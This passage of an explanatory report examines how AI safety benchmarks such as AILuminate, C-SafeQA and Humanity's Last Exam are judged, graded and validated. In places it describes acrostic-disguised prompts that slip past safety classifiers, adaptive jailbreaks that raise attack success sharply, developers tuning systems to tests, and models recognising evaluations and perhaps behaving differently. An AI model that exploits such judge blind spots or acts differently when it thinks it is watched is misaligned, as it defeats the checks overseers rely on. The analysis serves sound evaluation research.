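Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with both machine-translated and adapted versions. The models ranked similarly, but on criteria whose wording differed, 17.7% of the verdicts changed. Repeated grading alone changed 7.3%, so adaptation probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the difference. The translation would have been enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is best, but not for a developer who wants to fix particular answers, because some of the reported faults came from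 the rubric.

GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and specialist physicians accepted its proposals for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% themselves. Two other physicians then reviewed everything without knowing who or what had written it. The reviewers raised problems with 14.1% of the plain translations, 5.0% of the model's proposals and 6.7% of the specialists' own text. The last two figures suggest that builders can save specialists' time by asking them to choose and correct drafts. They don't show that the model writes better criteria than specialists, because the specialists had already rejected its bad proposals and probably rewrote the most difficult criteria.

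### AILuminate's judges

MLCommons, by contrast, asks for a single verdict on each answer, safe or unsafe. It hired two companies to label several systems' answers to AILuminate's practice prompts. Three raters labelled each answer, and the majority decided. The vote protects against one rater's mistake, but a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

MLCommons used these labels to train model judges. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because a judge has to recognise unsafe answers better than the systems it judges. They argue that it is feasible because the judge has one narrow task and MLCommons knows all the prompts in advance. They also combine several models into an ensemble, since a single judge might favour systems from its own developer. Some of the models in the ensemble are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further, and others are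 general language models given written instructions.

Each judge gives a probability that the answer is unsafe, and MLCommons takes into account how certain the judge is. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the probability of "unsafe", then

entropy = −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)]

With logarithms to base 2, entropy runs from 0, when the judge is certain, to 1, when it gives both labels the same probability. A judge that is 95% sure of "safe" has an entropy of 0.29, and one that is 60% sure has 0.97. If a tester accepts "safe" verdicts only when their entropy is below 0.5, the first verdict stands and the second is counted as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more unsafe answers but also mislabels more safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues say they can adjust this balance, but they don't give their thresholds.

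MLCommons chose a way of combining the judges that gives repeatable results and a low false-safe rate, meaning that few unsafe answers pass as safe. In return, it accepts a high false-unsafe rate, so the judges label many safe answers unsafe. It keeps the models, the training data and the combining rule confidential because a developer could otherwise use the same ensemble to filter its system's answers and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

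### Grades relative to a reference system

A system's score is its attack success rate (ASR) according to the judges. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

relative ratio = (system's score) / (reference score)

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Relative ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 |
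| Poor | 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference at the second-lowest score among systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. At least two such systems therefore always earn "Good" or better.

Suppose a company's assistant gives unsafe answers to 180 of the 12,000 official prompts, a score of 1.5%. If the reference score is 2%, the ratio is 0.75 and the grade is "Good". To earn "Excellent", the assistant would have to give no more than 12 unsafe answers. If it gives unsafe answers to 35 of 1,000 self-harm prompts and the reference score for that hazard is 1%, the ratio is 3.5, so the assistant is graded "Poor" on self-harm but still "Good" overall.

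If better open models later brought the overall reference score down to 1%, the ratio would rise to 1.5 and the unchanged assistant would drop to "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues intend this because they want the standard to rise as safer systems become available. But a buyer comparing grades from different years needs the scores as well.

### How judge errors change the rate

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in these scores. Two rates describe it. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe answers that the judge marks safe, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of safe answers that it marks unsafe. Together they determine the result:

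measured rate = true rate × (1 − false-safe rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-unsafe rate

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 prompts in each of two languages, and the judge makes different errors in each:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) |
| False-safe rate | 10% | 50% |
| False-unsafe rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe answers caught | 9 | 15 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 19.8 | 4.85 |
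| **Measured unsafe rate** | **2.88%** | **1.99%** |

The system is three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Language B as in Language A, yet the judge's results make it look safer in Language B. More than two-thirds of the answers the judge flags in Language A are harmless. When nearly all the answers are safe, even a low false-unsafe rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

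A tester who knows the two error rates can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false-unsafe rate) / (1 − false-safe rate − false-unsafe rate)

For Language A this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1%. For Language B it gives (0.01985 − 0.005) / 0.495 = 3%.

Sampling adds a separate uncertainty, because another 1,000 prompts would have produced somewhat different results. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), where *m* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of prompts. With their margins in percentage points, the measured rates are 2.88% ± 1.0 and 1.99% ± 0.9. Correcting a rate also widens its margin, because the tester divides the margin by the same 0.88 or 0.495. The corrected rates are 1.0% ± 1.2 and 3.0% ± 1.7. They are in the right order, but 1,000 prompts are barely enough to tell the two languages apart.

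Using more prompts without correcting the judge's errors would make the tester more confident in the wrong order. With 12,000 prompts in each language, the margins of error on the measured rates would shrink to about 0.3 points.

The tester also needs people to estimate the judge's error rates. If they check 1,000 random answers in Language A, they will find only about ten unsafe ones. A judge that misses one of the ten has an estimated false-safe rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Reading all the answers that the judge flagged, plus a random sample of those it passed, is more efficient. In Language A, reading the 29 flagged answers would remove all 20 false alarms. In Language B, most of the problem is among the 980 answers that the judge passed, 15 of which are unsafe. A random sample of 200 of these would contain about three unsafe answers.

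#### The effect on grades

Ghosh and colleagues write that judge error affects AILuminate's grades much less than its scores, because the reference system's score has the same bias. But the bias doesn't cancel out, because false alarms add a similar amount to every score and so pull the ratios between them towards 1. Suppose the judges make the errors given for Language A and the reference system's true rate is 1%, which they measure as 2.88%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% should get "Very Good", but the judges measure 2.44%, which is 0.85 times the reference system's measured rate, so it gets "Good". A system with a true rate of 3% should get "Poor", but the judges measure 4.64%, which is 1.6 times the reference system's, so it gets "Fair".

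If the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of safe answers, even a perfectly safe system would usually miss the top grade, "Excellent".

### Seven judges on Chinese answers

Yang and colleagues compared the verdicts of seven safety classifiers with C-SafeQA's labels for the answers to its disguised prompts. Most of the classifiers had false-safe rates above 50%. Qwen3Guard has two rows because it can also answer "disputed". The kappa values are derived from the published rates.

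| Judge | False-safe rate (%) | False-unsafe rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36.5 | 12.4 | 82.7 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 39.8 | 14.9 | 80.1 | 0.42 |
| MD-Judge | 53.2 | 7.7 | 83.1 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 54.6 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 0.43 |
| PolyGuard | 56.5 | 68.9 | 33.6 | −0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9 | 8.1 | 82.1 | 0.39 |
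| NeMo Guard | 74.3 | 5.7 | 80.7 | 0.25 |
| WildGuard | 76.9 | 3.1 | 82.1 | 0.26 |

About 80% of the answers are safe, so a judge that labelled everything safe would be about 80% accurate. Six of the seven judges barely improve on that. WildGuard misses twice as many unsafe answers as YuFeng-XGuard, yet their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. PolyGuard has a negative kappa because it flags a larger share of the safe answers than of the unsafe ones.

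A tester can correct for errors this large, but the correction widens the margin of error. For WildGuard, the margin would be about five times as wide.

The judges' errors also depend on the type of disguise. Two types use acrostics, in which the initial characters of lines or phrases spell out a message. The four models tested gave unsafe answers to 91% of the prompts of one type and 70% of the other, the highest rates in the dataset. No judge caught more than 26% of the unsafe answers to either type. A tester who relied on these judges would greatly underestimate how effective acrostics are. Correcting every result with one average error rate wouldn't fix this, because the judges miss far fewer unsafe answers to some other disguises.

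However, some "errors" in the table are not mistakes by the classifier. Yang and colleagues gave each classifier its own recommended instructions, so it may have applied its developer's definition of harm rather than C-SafeQA's private policy. For example, MD-Judge labels the translated sentence praising smoking "unsafe", as C-SafeQA does, while YuFeng-XGuard labels it safe. Most of C-SafeQA's labels also come from other language models, so if those models share a mistake, a correct classifier will be scored as wrong.

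### Ten languages in the joint exercise

The international joint exercise compared a model judge's labels with human labels across languages. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set was 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, but some languages had only part of it. Native speakers validated the translations. A third model judged the answers, and each institute had people label those in one to three languages.

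The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of the labels in six languages:

| Language | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |

The order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili or Malay, which both stayed at or below 5%. So a tester can't assume that a judge is reliable in a language just because models generally perform well in it.

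These disagreements are large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to measure. By the human labels, the share of acceptable answers in other languages was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English figure, and the two models' averages were 85.1% and 73.7%. An unchecked judge that mislabels 19% of the Japanese answers could hide or create a gap of that size. The disagreement rates can't be used to correct the judge's results, because they combine answers wrongly marked safe with answers wrongly marked unsafe.

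The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair must be in and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual advice with a warning, but the human annotator thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Reasonable people could differ about this answer, so some of the 18.9% may reflect an unclear standard rather than a poor judge.

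For Cantonese, the Canadian annotators found that the judge accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas as long as they gave no detailed steps, and that it failed to recognise that some personal information is deliberately public. Clearer instructions might fix both problems. The judge was also overconfident about whether something was fictional, such as a poem that the model might have made up. Better instructions may not supply the knowledge needed to tell.

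The human labels also have weaknesses. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing in future, which suggests annotators could see the judge's verdict. If so, some may have deferred to it when unsure, and the true rate of disagreement between annotators and the judge could be higher.

MLCommons had similar difficulty with a pilot test that combined images with text in English and ten other languages. It relied on human labels, and none of the automatic judges it tried reproduced them accurately.

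### Judges given a different definition of harm

Builders who want to apply a local or specialised standard usually write it into the judge's instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether this works. The team, from the University of Oxford and the model developer Cohere, gave 13 judges prompts in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. Professional annotators had already labelled each prompt's category and severity, so the team could work out the correct label under any definition. Most of the tests were on prompts, but the team reports similar results for answers.

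The judges first received an ordinary safety definition and then none, and their accuracy hardly changed. They then received two altered definitions. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On the prompts in the four languages other than English, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels, but they changed about 5%.

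A judge might be bad at following unusual instructions, so the team also tried a definition under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges applied it correctly to prompts about sport. But the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport.

The team then kept the altered definitions but removed every reference to safety, and had the judges sort prompts into "class 1" and "class 2". The judges changed their labels more than twice as often, though still not as often as they should have. This is good evidence that they could follow the definitions and that their safety training had held them back. It also suggests a simple remedy for builders, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge which adapts more easily to new instructions is also easier to mislead.

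Giving the judges extra facts had a more mixed effect. Explaining slang and events from after July 2024 raised their average F1 score on English prompts by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the other four languages did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges could already interpret them. A native speaker's glossary may therefore help a judge interpret new or obscure words, but it will not necessarily make the judge apply that speaker's idea of harm.

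AILuminate may be less exposed to this problem, because MLCommons trained some of its judges on labels that follow its own standard. The risk is greater for benchmarks that give an ordinary model a country's rules to apply. High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out the problem, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and its ability to follow a new definition. If only 15% of a dataset's labels depend on a local rule, a judge that never applied the rule could still agree with local annotators 85% of the time. Builders can detect this by having native speakers identify the answers whose labels depend on the local rule, and reporting the judge's agreement on those answers separately.

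## What the scores do and do not measure

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) only describes how a system answered one set of prompts, while buyers and regulators want to know whether the system will be safe in use. Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. They use "validity" to mean how well a test score supports the claims people base on it.

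### Content, construct and predictive validity

Content validity is how well a test covers the important parts of its subject. A test of the library assistant that asked only about book titles would have low content validity, because the assistant could also reveal readers' addresses. Builders of a safety dataset need to show that their prompts cover a defined list of harms and resemble the harmful requests real users send. Specialists and native speakers can help most here, since they notice which harms and phrasings are missing.

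A system's ASR depends on the mix of prompts as well as their range. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of prompts about weapons and 6% of prompts about self-harm. Its ASR on a dataset with equal numbers of each would be 3.25%. If 95% of the harmful requests it receives in use concern self-harm and the rest concern weapons, it will answer about 5.7% of them unsafely.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its builders claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats content and predictive validity as parts of it. A valid safety score should agree with other good measures of safety, and it shouldn't simply reflect something else, such as poor language skills. CroissantLLM's low attack success rate on XL-SafetyBench is a poor measure of safety because most of the model's answers were irrelevant or incoherent. To rule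 out such explanations, builders need benign counterparts to the harmful prompts, a check that the model understood the prompts, and a comparison with a safety test that someone else wrote.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later behaviour. To demonstrate it, a team would test several systems before release and then check whether those with the lowest ASRs gave real users the fewest unsafe answers. The team would need conversation logs, but these contain private information and only the companies running the systems hold them. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible even to use real users' prompts in AILuminate. The builders of the safety datasets described so far report no such study, so the predictive validity of their scores is unknown.

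### From a low rate to a safe product

A developer whose system gives unsafe answers to 1% of a dataset's prompts can conclude that the system is safe in use only if the judge is accurate and several other assumptions hold.

A dataset needs enough prompts that the result is unlikely to be due to luck. A system that gives no unsafe answers to 100 unrelated prompts could still have a true rate of unsafe answers of almost 3% on prompts of that kind. With 12,000 prompts, that upper limit falls to 0.025%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of prompt in the dataset, no matter how many prompts it has.

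Those prompts must also resemble what users will send. AILuminate's prompts reflect what its suppliers imagined malicious or vulnerable users would ask. Their guesses may be good, but nobody can tell how good without real requests to compare them with.

A score applies to a system in use only if it is the same system that the tester examined. Ghosh and colleagues tested some systems through developers' online interfaces, which can include extra safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters that its developer recommends. A library that gives its assistant access to readers' records also changes the system, because the assistant can reveal information it didn't have during the test.

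Test results usually count one attempt per prompt, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. A system that refuses a request will often refuse a rewording of it too, which lowers the figure. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

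Even an accurate rate doesn't determine how much harm a system does. If people have 10 million conversations a day with a system and one in 1,000 includes a harmful request, an unsafe rate of 1% on those requests means 100 unsafe answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answers contain, which the ASR doesn't show.

A bad result requires fewer assumptions to interpret than a good one. If a system often gives usable harmful answers to realistic prompts, it has a problem whether or not the dataset covers everything else. Safety datasets are therefore better for showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe.

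### How often builders check validity

Bean and colleagues examined how builders of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they answered the same questions about what its builders claim it measures, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions the builders draw.

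| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2 |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2 |
| Compares results with human performance | 32.4 |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. About 39% of the benchmarks included items chosen because they were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

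These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The model that screened the articles may have discarded some that qualified. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concern alignment, the category closest to safety, so the averages mostly describe tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies or consortia released without a conference paper.

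One of the review's eight recommendations is to measure only the intended property. If a task also requires another skill, Bean and colleagues advise testing that skill separately, as the comprehension checks described earlier do for languages. They also recommend analysing the errors models make, which for a safety dataset means reading the unsafe answers. If most were marked unsafe only because they lacked a disclaimer, the score is weak evidence of how often a model gives dangerous help.

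### BenchRisk's list of failures

A benchmark can have a good definition and still mislead a buyer, for example because developers have trained on its prompts. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, present BenchRisk, a method for scoring how well a benchmark guards against such problems. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which one could lead its users to a wrong conclusion, along with 196 precautions, which they call mitigations. Each failure belongs to one of five dimensions:

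- comprehensiveness: whether the test covers the intended use
- intelligibility: whether users will understand the results
- consistency: whether random variation could change the result
- correctness: whether the results are free of bias
- longevity: whether the test will remain reliable over time

Experts give each failure a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and each precaution reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set proportion. Two precautions that each halve the likelihood, for example, bring it down to 0.25. The benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in risk:

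points = original severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

One failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which reduces the likelihood by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds the points in each dimension and converts the totals to a scale from 0 (no risk reduced) to 100 (all known risk removed).

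| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
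| AIR-Bench (safety rules from laws and policies) | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 |
| Anthropic's crowdworker attacks | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |

AILuminate has the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks, and its weakest dimension is comprehensiveness. Most of the others score poorly on longevity because academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat their work. McGregor and colleagues point out that many of these benchmarks were useful for research but were never meant to guide decisions about real products.

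AILuminate's lead is probably exaggerated. Some of the people behind BenchRisk also helped build AILuminate, and they began their list with the problems and fixes they had recorded while working on its predecessor, version 0.5. The list therefore covers MLCommons's own precautions particularly well. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this order could favour the benchmarks they scored first, but say it could also count against those benchmarks. The scores also depend on judgement. When five members of the team separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions.

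A high BenchRisk score means that a benchmark's builders took many sensible precautions, but it doesn't show that systems with better AILuminate grades do less harm.

### Does expert authorship improve validity?

Tests of knowledge are the best place to look for an answer, because their questions have correct answers and people can take the same tests as the models. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were studying for doctorates. Other experts in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could search the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would have scored 25%.

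The gap between specialists' and non-specialists' scores is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. It also means that non-specialists can't reliably check the answer key. But the specialists missed about a third of the questions, so some of the questions or answers may have been faulty.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments, often with a picture. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the questions with 57 virologists. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, scored 43.8%. When compared with each virologist on the same questions, o3 outscored 94% of them.

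A newer companion test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says a score of 31% is above the median expert's, but warns that the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields. If those questions were easier or harder than average, it would be unfair to compare the experts' scores with a model's score on the whole set.

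SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test excludes general molecular and cell biology, as well as some virology that the experts who built it judged too hazardous. Leaving out the most dangerous material is responsible, but it means a high score is only indirect evidence of what a model knows about that material. A model that can answer questions about a failed experiment also may not be able to guide a novice through the whole procedure.

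#### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Experts who write test questions can still supply many wrong answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 difficult questions by specialists in dozens of subjects. Each question was tested on leading models before submission, and the organisers rejected those that the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection.

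In 2025, the research company FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (321 questions, according to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Using its own literature-search software and independent experts, FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. It classed roughly half as supported and a fifth as open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

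FutureHouse builds software for searching the literature, so it had a commercial interest in the result. A contradictory paper also doesn't prove an answer wrong, because papers can be mistaken. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of questions on health-related subjects, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result, so much of the dispute is about how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful. The organisers also started HLE-Rolling, a version that they update.

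In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, language models and their own specialists. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Most of the team work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The team used models' answers to help find errors and suggest corrections, so they may have missed errors that most models share. Some of the improvement may also come from moving the official answers closer to the models' answers.

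#### Why the filter collected errors

Keeping only the questions that models fail probably made the errors more common. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. Models answer 70% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so 285 of those remain. Models rarely match the wrong official answers, so 49 of the 50 faulty questions also remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to about 15% of the test.

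When builders keep only the prompts whose answers a judge flags as unsafe, they can also keep prompts that drew harmless answers. Suppose 3% of a probe model's answers to 1,000 prompts are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the safe answers. The team keeps about 46 prompts, 19 of which drew a harmless answer. Running them again with the same judge may not help, because it could repeat its mistakes. A specialist who read the answers to those 46 prompts could remove most of the 19 in an afternoon.

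Expertise therefore improves validity when experts have time to check one another's work and the rules for selecting items don't favour items with mistakes. But the virologists' results come from a test of knowledge, so they can't show that virologists write better adversarial prompts. The knowledge tests suggest that specialists should write and check rubrics about technical danger, because laypeople may do no better at this than non-specialists did on GPQA's questions.

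GPQA's comparison would also be easy to copy. Builders could ask specialists and laypeople to label the same 300 answers separately. If their labels agreed on fraud but not on chemistry, the builders would know to spend their budget for experts on chemistry. On questions of offence or custom, a disagreement between the groups would not show that either was wrong.

### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

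AILuminate sends each prompt once and scores one answer. This makes it easy to give every system the same test, but some harms develop only over several messages. A user might ask the library assistant whether a novel is out, then when it is due back, and then whether his sister owes a fine for anything due that day. Each answer might seem harmless, but together they could reveal what his sister has borrowed, which a rubric for single answers would miss.

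Fixed prompts also don't change when a model refuses. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted attacks to a particular system would get a much higher rate of unsafe answers than AILuminate does. They include a preliminary result from PRISM Eval, whose software repeatedly adjusts prompts based on the target model's responses. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues call their additional studies exploratory, and their summary of this one omits the number of prompts. The result suggests that a fixed test can greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it doesn't provide a way to correct a system's AILuminate score.

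Experts can also make fixed attacks more effective. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that on two of four leading systems, attacks assembled by experts exposed roughly ten times as many failures as random combinations, mostly in the same weak areas. The expert attacks exposed no failures on the other two systems.

Testers can make adaptive tests easier to compare across systems by making the same number of attempts against each system and reporting how many it withstood. A fixed dataset is still useful for checking whether an update has made a system worse, because the prompts stay the same.

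### Saturation, leakage and test recognition

A test is saturated when so many systems get nearly perfect scores that the scores no longer distinguish them. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older and popular test of general knowledge. A safety dataset is saturated when nearly every system has an ASR close to zero. The systems may have become safer, or they may only have learned to refuse those particular prompts.

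Prompts can leak into training data even if developers act in good faith, because public datasets get copied across the web. Bean and colleagues recommend including a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. This works only if people who copy the prompts also copy the string. Developers can also fit a system to a test without seeing the prompts, by repeatedly trying new versions and keeping whichever scores best. McGregor and colleagues report that ARC-AGI's builders suspect this happened with its private version after about 10,000 evaluations over four years.

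Testers can look for leakage by writing new items of the same kind. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because the originals had leaked. Similarly, if a system gives unsafe answers to 1% of a safety dataset's old prompts and 8% of new ones, it has probably learned the old ones. The new prompts might be harder, though, so testers should also try both sets on a model that finished training before the old prompts came out. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

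A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the prompts are new or hidden. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

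That study shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they behave better as a result. If models do behave better when they recognise a test, a safety dataset will underestimate how often they give unsafe answers in use. It could also overestimate this, because a model that treats a request as fictional may be more willing to answer it. Blunt one-line requests for something terrible are probably easy to recognise as tests, since few real users write that way. Prompts by native speakers who imitate ordinary messages, including slang and typing errors, may be harder to recognise. Dataset builders could check this by mixing their prompts with real messages and asking a model to pick out the tests.

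## Independence, secrecy and release

A sound dataset can become less useful over time, because developers may train on its prompts or the organisation that runs the test may come to depend on the companies it grades. Even when a test is third-party, developers may pay for it, help choose which systems are tested, or influence what gets published.

### AILuminate's members, sponsors and rules

MLCommons is legally a US trade association, and its board balances universities, small companies and large ones. According to MLCommons, people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and many universities have taken part in its safety working group. The first author of the AILuminate paper works at Nvidia, and one of the three chairs works at Google. The AI Verify Foundation, which helped develop the benchmark, belongs to Singapore's regulator IMDA. The group decides by consensus,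 so developers can hold up a proposal they dislike without having a majority.

MLCommons defends this arrangement by pointing out that its directors have a duty to its mission, that the group defines the tests openly and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. Its claim that there is little long-term incentive to cheat is weak, because MLCommons (2026) encourages companies to consult AILuminate results when they assess suppliers, so a better grade can help a developer win business.

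Developers also influenced which systems appeared in the first results. Ghosh and colleagues included the four vendors they thought were of greatest public interest (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), Mistral for the planned French version, and an early OLMo model from a non-profit as a control. MLCommons worked with vendors to pick one advanced model and one cheaper or more accessible one. Sponsors could choose to have their systems included. They weren't entitled to a better grade, but a sponsor that expected a poor one could stay out.

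MLCommons later announced a policy meant to give developers notice and a practice test without delaying results too much. Notice lets developers fix a badly configured filter, but it also gives them time to tune the system to the test.

In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans a testing service that developers can build into their work before release, and a risk label for non-specialist buyers. Google and Microsoft are backing a label that could appear on their own products. BenchRisk gave AILuminate points for restricting on-demand tests, and more frequent testing could also weaken that restriction.

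Several rules limit gaming. Developers may not use techniques that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer. If they advertise a result, the system they offer must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, correct the record publicly or ban a system permanently, even for an accidental violation. But a developer's own declaration is weak evidence, and a ban deters sponsors only if they believe MLCommons would impose it.

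#### Control over publication

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the practice or demo tests. This stops developers from advertising flattering practice scores, and outsiders from publishing embarrassing ones. It is unclear how the ban fits with the Creative Commons licence on the demo prompts, which lets anyone use them with credit. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks, although this is one of the main ways to check whether a safety score is valid.

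MLCommons says that official results "can be published", which doesn't require a developer to publish a bad one. If developers may keep poor results private, the published grades will look better than the average of all results. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a stricter rule, under which NIST posts results for every system that organisations submit to this testing programme and names the organisations. The programme covers quantum devices, genetics and video rather than harmful prompts, but a safety benchmark could adopt the same rule.

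MLCommons also withholds model names while a benchmark is in development. Its report on the draft jailbreak benchmark does not identify the models tested, all of which are open-weight. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested on AILuminate became less safe under jailbreak attacks. Buyers can learn from the draft that jailbreaks work, but not which models resist them best.

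### Data companies that sell to developers

Data companies have a different conflict of interest, because they may test models made by their own customers. Scale AI works for model developers and governments, and publishes benchmarks such as FORTRESS. Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025, so Scale is hardly a third party when it tests Meta's models.

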